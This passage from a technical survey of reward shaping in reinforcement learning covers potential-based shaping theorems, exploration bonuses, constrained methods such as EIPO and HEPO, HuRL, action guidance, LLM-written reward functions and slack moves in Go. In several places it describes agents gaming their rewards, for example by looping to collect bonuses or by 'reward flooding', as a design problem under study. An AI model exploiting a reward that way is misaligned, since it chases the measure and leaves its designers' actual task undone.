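A bad potential therefore does no more lasting damage than a bad starting guess, which experience corrects as long as the agent keeps exploring.

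The two agents also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, because Φ(s) changes them all by the same amount. This includes agents that take the action with the highest Q-value, with or without occasional random moves. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming the equivalence for neural networks, or for policies that depend on the absolute size of the Q-values.

The equivalence suggests using the optimal value function as the potential, as Ng and colleagues recommended. This function gives the highest return the agent can still achieve from each state. In the corridor it is 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3. With this potential, every step towards the goal, including the last, has a combined reward of zero, and every step back from cells 1, 2 and 3 has one between -0.19 and -0.15. The agent would only need to look one step ahead. But a designer who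 knew these values would already have solved the task, so potentials used in practice are approximations.

Designers sometimes want to score actions as well as states, which is harder to do safely. Wiewiora and two co-authors showed in 2003 that an agent trained with an action-dependent potential must add that potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and co-authors later proposed a way to convert any ordinary reward into an action-dependent potential that changes over time. Forbes and colleagues recount a 2022 proof that this method protects only the first action of an episode. The paper containing that proof instead reduces the weight of the extra reward to zero during training, which protects the optimum but removes the guidance in the later stages.

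### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as the agent learns. In 2012 Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved that this preserves the optimal policies if the extra reward for each step is

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the potential in use when the agent leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the potential in use when it arrives in s′. The sum collapses as before because the agent loses the same potential on leaving a state that it gained on arriving.

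Suppose the agent arrives in cell 3 while Φ(3) = 0.9, and the designer halves Φ(3) to 0.45 before the agent leaves. The agent gains 0.9 on arrival but loses only 0.45 on leaving, so half the potential remains in its return. If the designer raises the value again before each visit, the agent can collect extra reward by returning repeatedly. For the rewards to cancel, the designer must change the value either before the agent arrives or after it leaves.

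Unlike a fixed potential, a changing one is not equivalent to a set of starting estimates, as Devlin and Kudenko also proved.

Bahrpeyma identifies two practical limits of the theorem. One concerns what the potential depends on. If the potential follows a preset schedule, the guarantee holds once the state includes the time. If the potential depends on the agent's value estimates or stored experience, any guarantee applies to a much larger process that includes the learner, not to the optimal policies of the original task.

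An agent that uses replay stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the state a stored step arrives at but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the theorem doesn't apply. Recomputing both with the current potential restores the cancellation. The agent then learns from a single valid potential at any moment, but that potential changes with each update, and the theorem doesn't establish how well a neural network learns as the potential changes.

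### Exploration bonuses that the agent pays back

Many agents receive a bonus for reaching states that are new to them or hard to predict. These bonuses help agents explore but can also distract them. In one experiment, an agent in a simulated maze got stuck watching a television that showed random images, which it could never learn to predict.

Forbes and colleagues convert these bonuses into potential-based rewards. Their simplest method gives every bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, then subtracts the total, adjusted for discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent earns a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. The final deduction is 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72. Discounted back to the start, the deduction is 2.71, which equals the discounted value of the three bonuses.

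The optimal policy stays the same because an equal later deduction offsets every bonus, and the agent can't change the deductions it has already incurred. This requires that a bonus never depend on the agent's later actions. Most exploration bonuses meet this condition, but "empowerment", which rewards the agent for having many possible futures, does not.

ELLA does not cancel bonuses after a failed episode, so that they keep guiding the agent. Forbes and colleagues argue that deducting bonuses only at the end of an episode preserves their guidance, because an agent takes a long time to connect the deduction with bonuses it earned much earlier. The benefit therefore depends on the agent learning imperfectly. The delay can also teach the agent, wrongly, that states late in an episode are bad. To reduce this effect, Forbes and colleagues subtract the average bonus from each bonus, so that the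 final deduction averages zero. A more general version spreads the deduction over the episode. Deducting each bonus immediately is also safe, but then the agent receives no extra reward.

In tests on two small grid tasks, these methods kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and sometimes sped up training. But according to Bahrpeyma, such corrections did no better than unshaped exploration on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare. ADOPS, a 2025 method by Forbes and co-authors, kept the benefit of the bonus there. It uses the agent's value estimates to correct the bonus only where the bonus would change which action is best.

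Bahrpeyma's framework collects the conditions behind each guarantee:

| Extra reward | Further conditions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed potential | zero in terminal states, or bounded if the task never ends | same optimal policies |
| Potential that changes over time | matching arrival and departure values; the state includes whatever the potential depends on | same optimal policies |
| Exploration bonus with repayment | the episode ends; no bonus depends on later actions | same optimal policies |
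| ADOPS | training settles on stable policies; its corrections hold at every step | same optimal policies |
| Potential based on the agent's whole history | bounded and increasing during training | return eventually comes within any chosen margin of the optimum |

### The optimum is protected, but the learning is not

These guarantees don't ensure that the agent will learn faster or reach the optimal policy in the time available. Lee and colleagues, for example, found that potential-based shaping performed poorly on robot benchmarks. Bahrpeyma cites a 2025 experiment by Henrik Müller and Daniel Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential improved learning with neural networks, although the constant makes no difference in theory.

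The scale of the potential matters for the same reason. With Φ(s) = 30s in the corridor, the shaping term subtracts 90 on the last step, far more than the goal reward of 1 adds. The optimum is the same, but an agent reaching the goal for the first time receives a large penalty. Harutyunyan and colleagues avoid choosing a scale by learning many policies from the same experience, each with a different heuristic or scale, and letting them vote on each action. On two standard benchmarks, the vote did at least as well as an ensemble with carefully tuned scales. The potentials helped even though the agent acted at random while learning, so they could not guide its exploration. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to reward information spreading faster between estimates.

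Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the gap between the guarantee of policy invariance and what agents learn. They preregistered their conditions, measures and main statistical tests. Their agents had to cross a 9 × 9 grid through a single opening in a barrier, which was a wall in one task and a line of lava in the other. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. The map changed each time, and the agents had no memory and saw only the 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells around them. The task reward was close to 1 for reaching the goal quickly and 0 for failing to reach it within 324 steps.

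One potential measured the straight-line distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles, and another measured the shortest path through the opening. Both rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. For comparison, a non-cancelling bonus rewarded the agent for straight-line progress without penalizing it for moving away. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained 10 agents in each of 16 conditions for 3 million steps per agent.

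The table shows the average success rate over training and, in brackets, how many of the 10 runs never learned.

| Training reward | Lava, 7 × 7 view | Lava, 5 × 5 view | Wall, 7 × 7 view | Wall, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.56 (1) | 0.44 (2) | 0.89 (0) | 0.94 (0) |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 (3) | 0.45 (1) | 0.90 (0) | 0.82 (0) |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 (0) | 0.79 (0) | 0.88 (0) | 0.65 (3) |
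| Non-cancelling bonus | 0.00 (10) | not tested | 0.00 (10) | not tested |
| Straight-line potential, lower near lava | 0.47 (1) | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Shortest-path potential plus 1 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.61 (2) |

The non-cancelling bonus prevented learning in all 20 runs. An agent that moves back and forth between two cells can collect up to about 2.0 in discounted bonuses, while one that walks straight to the goal gets at most 1 in bonuses and less than 1 in task reward. With the straight-line potential, which used the same distances, the agent learned in most runs, so the failures occurred because the bonuses didn't cancel.

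In the lava task, the shortest-path potential beat the straight-line potential with both views. It also beat the task reward alone, although with the larger view that result was barely significant (p = 0.0499). By the end of training, agents given only the task reward seldom died. They mostly ran out of time because they couldn't find the opening, and the shortest-path potential led agents to it. But calculating this potential requires a full map, which the agents never saw. The gain may therefore come largely from the extra information, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of shaping.

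The straight-line potential did not speed up learning in any of the four settings. In the wall task with the smaller view, it slowed learning significantly, from 0.94 to 0.82, even though the theorem applies equally to both potentials.

#### More deaths in lava

Both potentials increased early deaths. In the first 500,000 training steps, this share of episodes ended in lava:

| Training reward | 7 × 7 view | 5 × 5 view |
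|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Shortest-path potential | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Straight-line potential | 53.3% | 58.2% |

Khabibullaev and Dandekar had used the terminal rule to predict the increase. Their potentials are negative, but lava has a potential of zero because it is a terminal state. With the straight-line potential, an agent halfway to the goal gets about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Over the whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same extra reward, so the task reward still makes the goal the better choice, but an agent that has hardly ever reached the goal has not yet learned this. Lowering the potential of cells next to the lava did not help.

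These deaths only waste time when the agent is simulated, but they could be unacceptable for a physical robot, and policy invariance does not prevent them.

#### Loops without an explanation

In the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential went in loops and never learned the task, while all ten agents with only the task reward learned it.

The form of the reward suggests a cause, since it splits into two parts:

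F = [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s′)

The first part measures progress. The second is positive whenever the potential is negative, so the agent gets a small reward at every step, even if it only turns on the spot, and a larger one the further it is from the goal. Discounting makes these rewards cancel over the episode. But the learning algorithm also uses shorter stretches and rescales the rewards, so the cancellation may be lost in training. In the three failed runs, episodes that ran out of time had a higher undiscounted total (2.51 to 2.77) than those that reached the goal (2.11 to 2.14).

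To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states, which turned the small reward for standing still into a small penalty. Two of ten agents still never learned, and loops were about as common as before, so that reward can't be the whole cause. They suggest that a small view may make the shaped values too hard to learn, or that rescaling the rewards may be responsible, but they tested neither idea.

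The study is small, with two simple tasks, ten runs per condition and one learning algorithm at its default settings. The measurements of deaths and loops were exploratory, and the researchers chose to test the shifted potential after seeing the loops. They found no clear evidence that shaping helps more when the agent sees less. The failures still show that a valid potential can make an agent do worse within a fixed training budget.

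### Potentials written by language models

The theorem holds for any potential, so a designer could let a language model write one without relying on it to be accurate. Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, propose a system in which a language model splits a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current one. The potential is Φ(s, g), where g is the subgoal. They offer a proof that the scores can't change the optimal policies, however wrong the scores are.

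The proof has a gap where the subgoal changes. The agent gains the potential for the old subgoal g when it arrives but gives up the potential for the new subgoal g′ when it leaves, so the two don't cancel. If the model scores a finished subgoal at 1 and a fresh one at 0, the agent keeps a bonus for every subgoal it completes. Because the system replans regularly, an agent might collect these bonuses repeatedly by undoing its work. Using the new subgoal's potential on arrival, as Devlin and Kudenko's formula requires, would close the gap.

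Hounwanou and colleagues checked their result on a three-state problem with four different potentials, and the optimal policy stayed the same each time. But their check does not enforce the terminal rule. One of the four potentials was 1 everywhere, including the terminal state, which happens to favour finishing. A constant potential of −3 would have made the agent stay at the start forever, for a return of 2.0 instead of 1.47.

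They did not test whether the scores speed up learning, but they tested the planning separately on 20 grid tasks with a 14-billion-parameter model. Its plans covered 54.8 percent of the subgoals in hand-written solutions, and each added about five unnecessary ones. In a trial of the full system, the program that checks for completed subgoals did not recognise the wording of the model's plans.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) measured learning in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. They gave a vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, pairs of images of a simulated robot arm and had it pick the image closer to the goal. They trained a neural network on these choices to produce a score, which they used as the potential. They capped it at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, so that reaching the goal would still bring a positive reward.

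The models were small, and their accuracy across seven tasks ranged from 48 to 75 percent. Always picking the same side would score 49.5 percent. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80 percent of the time, although it saw every pair in both orders.

Even so, average returns in all seven tasks were higher than with the task reward alone, though only slightly in the two where the labels were no better than chance. When Müller and Kudenko added the learned score directly to the task reward instead, it interfered with learning in three tasks. These comparisons are based on five runs per method and task.

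A further test, with 20 runs per setting, replaced the model with correct labels and flipped a chosen share of them. Agents learned faster when the labels were more accurate. Even when every label was wrong, agents still learned the task, as the theorem would suggest, and by the end of training they did better than agents with no potential. Some of the benefit may therefore come from more varied exploration rather than from what the model knows about the task.

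Müller and Kudenko retrain the potential during learning and cite Devlin and Kudenko's theorem as evidence that this is safe. But their program recomputes all stored rewards with the latest potential, so the agent learns from a series of fixed potentials, which the theorem does not cover. They also argue that inaccurate labels can only reduce the gain in learning speed, not make the learned policy worse. Inaccurate labels do leave the optimal policy unchanged, but an agent may not learn that policy. The three looping agents in the grid experiment had an accurate potential and still finished training without learning the task.

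## Constraints on task performance, and terms chosen by their results

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, but training often stops before the agent has found it. A designer may care more about the policy the agent has when training stops. One way to protect that policy's task performance is to set a floor for the task return J and raise the weight on the task reward whenever J falls below it. Another is to keep a heuristic term only if agents trained with it achieve a higher J.

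### A floor and a moving weight

With a floor c, the designer wants the policy that maximises

J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ c

A learning algorithm can't easily restrict its search to policies that meet the floor. It can instead penalise policies for missing it and adjust the size of the penalty during training. The adjustable weight is a Lagrange multiplier, written here as μ and never negative. The agent maximises

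J(π) + H(π) + μ(J(π) − c)

Since μc is the same for every policy, this amounts to maximising (1 + μ)J + H. At each step the agent receives the task reward multiplied by 1 + μ, plus the heuristic term. After each round of training, the program measures J and updates the multiplier:

μ ← μ − η(J(π) − c)

Here η is a step size, and the program sets μ to zero if the update would make it negative. μ rises while J is below the floor, giving the task reward more weight, and falls once J is above it, so the heuristic term has more influence again.

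Suppose the corridor has γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.3 per step to the right, a floor of 0.5 and η = 0.1, and the agent finds the best policy for the current weight in every round. Finishing is the best policy only when μ exceeds 0.121.

| Round | μ | Best policy | J | Change in μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | never finish | 0 | +0.050 |
| 2 | 0.050 | never finish | 0 | +0.050 |
| 3 | 0.100 | never finish | 0 | +0.050 |
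| 4 | 0.150 | go straight | 0.729 | −0.023 |
| 5 | 0.127 | go straight | 0.729 | −0.023 |
| 6 | 0.104 | never finish | 0 | +0.050 |

From here on, μ keeps crossing 0.121. In the long run the agent goes straight in about 69 percent of rounds, so its average J settles at the floor of 0.5, although neither of its two policies has a J of 0.5. If training stops after round 6, the designer gets an agent that never reaches the goal. Real agents change their policies gradually, which should make these swings smaller, but measuring the J of the final policy before relying on it is still worthwhile.

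### A floor set by the task reward alone

Designers rarely know what number to choose for c. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces EIPO, a method for exploration bonuses. It sets the floor to the task performance of a second policy, which learns at the same time from the task reward alone.

In its ideal form, EIPO requires J to equal the best possible task return, so the heuristic term can only choose among policies that tie on J, as under strict priority. Because the best possible return isn't known in advance, EIPO uses the second policy as a reference instead. If the agent earns more than this reference, μ falls and leaves more room for exploration. This could never happen with an optimal reference, because no policy could beat it.

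Chen and colleagues first tried this on a small map. The agent got a reward of 1 for every step it spent at a spot at the top. Dots in a corridor at the bottom changed position in each episode, so they kept producing exploration bonuses. The dots distracted an agent trained on the plain sum of both rewards, and it did worse than one trained without the bonus. EIPO did better than both. Its multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, levelled off around the time the agent found the reward, and rose after about a million steps.

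They then compared the methods on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They measured the probability of improvement, which is roughly the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another by any margin. Adding the bonus with a fixed weight had a 0.49 probability of improvement over training on the task reward alone, so it was about as likely to do worse as to do better. EIPO's probability was 0.65, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.67.

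Two further comparisons suggest that the floor itself contributed. One alternative method also trained two policies and kept them similar, but it set no floor and did no better than the bonus with rescaled task rewards. Another method reduced the bonus on a fixed schedule, which helped, but EIPO still beat it with probability 0.59. In the game Carnival, EIPO's multiplier fell late in training as the score jumped, which means the agent benefited from more exploration when a fading schedule would have allowed less.

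The gains were less consistent in a preliminary test with a different exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suspect that either this bonus was worse or the multiplier's starting value and step size need to be tuned for each bonus. EIPO may therefore still need some tuning, though less than the tuning it replaces.

### A floor set by the heuristic alone

In many robot tasks, a policy that learns only from the task reward learns very little, so requiring another policy to match it is a weak constraint. Lee and colleagues' method, HEPO, instead uses a policy trained on the heuristic term alone. The main policy maximises J + H and must do at least as well as the heuristic policy on J. Each policy collects half of the experience and both learn from all of it, so HEPO needs no more experience than ordinary training. EIPO instead collects experience with one policy at a time and needs a rule for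 switching between them.

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 29 simulated robot tasks, nine from the IsaacGym benchmark and 20 that require two robot hands. The task reward was distance or speed for robots that move around, and success or failure for those that manipulate objects. The heuristic terms came with the benchmarks, whose developers had engineered them heavily. With five runs per method, HEPO beat training on the heuristic alone with probability 62 percent, and the confidence interval stayed above 50 percent. That is a modest advantage, but none of the other methods had any:

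- Training on the task reward alone did worse than training with heuristics.
- Potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone.
- EIPO beat the task reward alone but not the heuristic alone.
- A weighted sum of both rewards did slightly worse than the heuristic alone, possibly because different tasks need different weights.

A further experiment used less polished heuristics. Twelve graduate students with varying experience in robotics each wrote a reward function for a robot arm that has to open a cabinet. They had little time, but they could train an agent, watch videos of it and revise the function. Half of them used HEPO to train the agent and half used the standard algorithm PPO, so that the rewards wouldn't all suit one method. Lee and colleagues then trained agents on all twelve final reward functions with each method.

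Scores are scaled so that 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the return of PPO with the benchmark's own heuristic. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94, against 0.44 for PPO on the students' heuristics alone and 0.00 for potential-based shaping. HEPO did significantly better than PPO on nine of the twelve reward functions. Some of the students' versions differed from the original mainly in their weights. One, for example, gave the penalty for large movements a weight of 1 instead of 7.5. Two others had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

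These numbers probably overstate what the constraint contributes. HEPO's main policy also received the task reward, which PPO on the heuristic alone did not, and the published comparison for the students' rewards does not include a plain weighted sum. The zero for potential-based shaping applies only to the conversion Lee and colleagues tried. They used each heuristic reward directly as the potential, although such a reward measures a single step and can depend on the action. A potential that estimated future return might have done better. All twelve reward functions were also for one task.

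Replacing the reference isolates part of HEPO's design. On a few standard tasks, including the cabinet task, HEPO with a task-only reference did better than training on the task reward alone, but much worse than normal HEPO and sometimes worse than training on the heuristic alone.

Lee and colleagues note that HEPO isn't guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy, and that it has to train two policies, which may take too much memory for large language models. The lack of a convergence guarantee matters less if training is short.

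### When the reference policy is poor

Both methods depend on their reference policies. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.3, HEPO's reference policy never reaches the goal, so the floor is zero and μ never rises. If μ starts at zero, the agent maximises J + H and never finishes, which is the failure the designer wanted to prevent.

EIPO would work in this case. An agent that explores five cells at random soon finds the goal, so the task-only policy sets the floor at 0.729. The multiplier then rises above 0.121 and stays there. But if success requires one particular sequence of 20 actions, the task-only policy is likely to fail throughout training, and EIPO's floor is zero too. EIPO needs a task reward that the agent can find, while HEPO needs a heuristic that leads to decent task performance. A designer who is sure of neither could require the agent to match the better of the two references,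 but would then have to train a third policy.

Even a good reference protects only what J measures. For example, a robot may still receive the full reward for opening a cabinet if it tears the door off.

### Fading the heuristic out

A designer can also let the heuristic guide the early part of training and then withdraw it. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called HuRL. It starts from a guess Φ(s) of the return that the agent can still earn from each state. With a mixing coefficient m between 0 and 1, the agent trains on

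reward: r + (1 − m)γΦ(s′)

discount factor: mγ

At m = 0 the agent considers only its next step and uses Φ to estimate the reward after that. At m = 1 it no longer uses Φ and trains on the original task. HuRL increases m during training, so the agent's horizon starts short and gradually grows to that of the original task.

In the corridor, guesses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for cells 0 to 3 lead the agent straight to the goal even at m = 0. If the designer mistakenly gives cell 2 a guess of 2 instead of 0.6, the agent at m = 0 steps back from cell 3, since 0.9 × 2 is more than the goal reward of 1. It reaches the goal only after m passes 0.78. A bad guess therefore does no permanent harm if the schedule raises m far enough, but it wastes the training before that point.

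HuRL is closely related to potential-based shaping. Up to a change that preserves the ranking of policies, its reward is r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the potential-based formula with the original γ, but the agent discounts by the smaller mγ. This mismatch breaks the invariance guarantee until m reaches 1, but it lets the agent rely on the guess for long-term consequences. With ordinary potential-based shaping, the agent would still have to work these out for itself, even if Φ already contained them.

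Cheng and colleagues split the policy's shortfall from the optimum into two parts. One comes from imperfect learning of the modified task and tends to shrink when the horizon is short. The other comes from errors in the guess, Φ, and disappears at m = 1. Adding a constant to Φ changes neither part, because only the differences between states matter. In one example with a chain of ten states, even the values of a random policy were a good enough guess. They had the right trend from state to state, and the agent found the optimal policy with m at or below 0.5. The values of a short-sighted policy were a worse guess, although that policy earned more from the starting state than the random one.

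Cheng and colleagues also tested HuRL on a simulated arm that received a reward of −1 at every step until it reached a target. The guess was based mainly on the distance to the target. Over 30 runs, the HuRL agent reached the best performance much faster than an agent without the guess. That agent and one with potential-based shaping both struggled to learn. With guesses learned from earlier data, HuRL also sped up learning in four locomotion tasks, but the gain was small in one and the agent may have settled on a worse policy in another. All these results are for schedules they tuned separately for each task and heuristic.

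In tests by Lee and colleagues, HuRL did not beat the heuristic alone on the 29 robot tasks, and it scored 0.00 with the students' rewards. Lee and colleagues again gave HuRL a reward for single steps instead of the estimate of future return it is designed to use, which may explain much of the difference.

### A main agent that never receives the heuristic reward

In *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020), the main agent trains only on the sparse task reward, while an auxiliary agent trains on a shaped reward that contains the heuristic terms. At the start, the auxiliary agent chooses 95 percent of the actions. Both agents learn from the resulting experience, with a correction for actions the other one chose, so the main agent sees successes it would have been unlikely to find by itself. The auxiliary agent's share of the actions later declines, in most versions to zero.

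The tests used a simplified real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. In the hardest of three tasks, the task reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win but 7 for every combat unit, so an agent could earn more by building one extra combat unit than by winning. In one recorded game, an agent with the shaped reward still hadn't won after 6,000 game ticks, while a guided agent was about to win after 440.

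The table shows the average task reward over ten runs. In some versions, the program skipped updates from batches of experience that contained no reward.

| Training method | Attack the enemy | Produce combat units | Defeat a random opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 3.30 | 0.00 | −0.07 |
| Shaped reward | 10.00 | 9.57 | 0.08 |
| Guidance, short handover | 11.00 | 2.95 | −0.06 |
| Guidance, short handover, with skipping | 11.00 | 9.48 | −0.05 |
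| Guidance, long handover | 11.00 | 8.31 | 0.11 |
| Guidance, long handover, with skipping | 11.00 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

The score of 0.52 is far above the shaped agent's 0.08, but it varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.35) and depended on both the long handover and the skipping. Skipping made the same agent worse at producing combat units. Guidance with a short handover failed completely against the random opponent, presumably because the guidance ended before the main agent had learned to win.

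Keeping the heuristic out of the main agent's reward did not fully remove its influence either, because it still determined what experience that agent learned from. In the second task, the shaped agent harvested all the resources before it built any combat units, since harvesting also earned reward. Main agents with a long handover learned to do the same, while those with a short handover and skipping learned to harvest and build at the same time.

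### A reward that suits a limited agent

So far the task reward has been the standard, and the heuristic a temporary aid. But an agent with lasting limits may do better if a different reward permanently replaces the task reward.

Consider agents in the corridor that plan a fixed number of steps ahead, take the first step of the best plan and then plan again. If several plans tie for best, they choose at random. Assume that a step left from cell 0 leaves the agent where it is. These are the values of J that they achieve:

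| Reward | Plans 2 steps ahead | Plans 3 steps ahead | Plans without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 0.524 | 0.663 | 0.729 |
| With a bonus of 0.1 | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| With a bonus of 0.3 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |

With the task reward alone, the two-step planner wanders in cells 0 and 1 because the goal is beyond its planning range. Either bonus fixes this. The agent without a planning limit gains nothing from a bonus because it already finds the best route.

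A bonus of 0.3 works well for the two-step planner but makes the three-step planner fail. From cell 3, finishing at once yields 1.3, while stepping back, returning and then finishing takes three steps and yields 0.27 + 0.81 × 1.3 = 1.323. The three-step planner therefore takes the detour, and when it is back in cell 3 it makes the same calculation again, so it never finishes. The two-step planner doesn't look far enough ahead to evaluate the whole detour, so it goes straight to the goal.

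Around 2010, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg framed this observation as a design question, the optimal reward problem. They separated the designer's goal from the reward that guides the agent. If A(r) is the policy that agent A learns from reward r, the designer should choose the r that maximises J(A(r)). The task reward is normally one of the candidates, so the best candidate gives at least as high a J as the task reward. It gives a higher J only if the agent is limited, for example by a short planning horizon, little experience or an incomplete view of its surroundings.

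Whether a reward works depends on the agent as well as the task. A designer might choose the bonus of 0.3 because it works for the two-step planner, but it fails as soon as the planner improves. Similarly, in Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's traffic experiments, larger networks exploited a reward that had worked for smaller ones. The designer should therefore test the reward again when the agent changes substantially.

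### Two levels of optimisation

Computing J(A(r)) requires training an agent, so the optimal reward problem contains one optimisation inside another. The inner optimisation changes the agent's policy to earn more of its reward, and the outer one changes that reward to increase J. In 2020, for instance, Yujing Hu and colleagues used the outer optimisation to learn where to give a heuristic term more weight and where to give it less.

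*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes how DeepMind trained agents at two levels to play Capture the Flag in Quake III Arena, a first-person video game. Two teams try to steal each other's flags, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. The result arrives after thousands of actions. The game also awards points for events such as capturing a flag, with 13 possible point values. Each agent had its own table that assigned an internal reward to each value.

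At the inner level, each agent learned to maximize its internal reward. At the outer level, 30 agents trained at the same time, and the program compared pairs of them by their estimated chances of winning. An agent that did clearly worse copied the better one's policy, internal rewards and training settings. The program then changed some of the copied values by 20 percent and waited at least 1,000 games before changing them again. An internal reward for a minor event could therefore grow only if the agents that had it tended to win.

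Agents that received only the result of the match as a reward learned nothing. Agents rewarded with the game's standard points improved, but levelled off below strong human players. Agents with evolved rewards surpassed strong human players, and a team of two captured on average 16 more flags per game than a team of two humans. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the evolved rewards, because the agents that had them also used a different network design and trained in a population that tuned other settings.

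The outer level selected for winning against other agents in the population, which isn't quite the same as winning against any opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently on one fixed map by avoiding the routes the agents preferred. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25 percent of the time.

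### Rewards written by language models

A language model can propose candidates for the outer level by writing reward functions as short programs. The designer can then train an agent on each candidate, and should choose which candidates to keep based on how often the agent succeeds at the task.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong with these programs. The main tasks were small grid worlds in which an agent may have to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. In one version, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the reward once. In another, it could revise the reward up to three times after seeing the results of short training runs. The table shows the average success rate at the end of training, over ten runs.

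| Task | Task reward only | Written once | Revised | Written by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The written rewards helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps that an agent rarely completed by chance. In LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find its way, the average success rate was highest with no heuristic.

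Wang and colleagues found two common faults. In the first, which they call reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for reaching the goal. In DoorKey, one program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, these rewards total 2 if they continue forever, while reaching the goal earns at most about 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time. The other common fault was misunderstanding the environment, such as by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

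Before each revision, a program checked the results for signs of these faults. If the average return was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20 percent, it warned the language model that the agent might be collecting reward without doing the task. This rule also raised false alarms. In a three-run test on KeyCorridor, switching the rule off increased success from 71 to 100 percent.

It isn't clear how much the agent's results contributed to the improvement. When the language model saw only the numbers, with no description of possible faults, success fell to 68.6 percent in DoorKey and 11.5 percent in KeyCorridor. Adding a fixed list of common faults, without saying which had occurred, raised it to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. Much of the benefit therefore came from general advice that the model could have received before it wrote anything.

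Wang and colleagues ran a stricter comparison in which they gave that advice to the one-shot version too. They used three language models on two tasks, and none of the six differences between revising and writing once was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Writing four rewards and selecting among them, with the same amount of training, was also competitive with revising. The evidence for choosing rewards by their results is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular way of revising them.

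Choosing reward terms by their results is difficult early in training, when hardly any agent succeeds. *RHYVE* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares candidate rewards by copying a partly trained agent, training each copy briefly on a different reward and measuring how well it does the task. On the cabinet task, the rankings were unstable while the agent was weak, or favoured a reward that was useful only at the start. They became informative once the agent had learned more. A sparse task reward therefore makes it harder to choose between candidate rewards, as well as to train the agent, because two candidates look equally good if neither copy ever succeeds.

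The best reward can also change during training. Wu and colleagues started some agents on a reward with frequent feedback, then switched to one closer to the task. Over eight runs, agents with a short first phase averaged a peak success score of 0.389 and a final score of 0.163, compared with 0.215 and 0.022 for agents trained only on the later reward. Doubling the length of the first phase removed most of the gain in peak score. When language models wrote the candidate rewards, the best schedule differed between sets of candidates.

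## Learned game players: winning first, then margin and speed

A program that learns a game by playing against itself has an exact task reward, because the rules determine who won. Strong Go and chess programs can learn from that reward alone, but it is the same for a narrow, slow win as for a large, quick one. Some developers have therefore added terms for margin or speed. In games much longer than chess or Go, developers have also added rewards for intermediate progress, because programs learn inefficiently when the only reward comes at the end.

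### Slack moves

In Go, the player with more points at the end wins, whatever the margin. AlphaGo and its successors use neural networks to estimate the chance of winning, and their search favours moves that keep this chance high. Once ahead, they often play slack moves, which give up points without changing the winner. *Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the reward, which is 1 for any win and 0 for any loss.

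If one move is certain to win by 20.5 points and another by 1.5 points, both have a value of 1, so small errors in the network's estimates decide between them. (Scores end in a half because White usually gets 7.5 points for moving second.) If the larger win is even slightly riskier, the program has reason to prefer the smaller one. A program that is far behind has a similar problem, since all its moves have a value near 0. This makes it hard to play well in handicap games, where the stronger player starts at a disadvantage.

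Slack moves do no harm if the terminal objective is only to win, but they matter to people who study the program's games to find the best move, and to anyone who also cares about the score. Maximising the average margin instead can make a program lose more often. In the following example, each move loses by 5.5 points when it fails.

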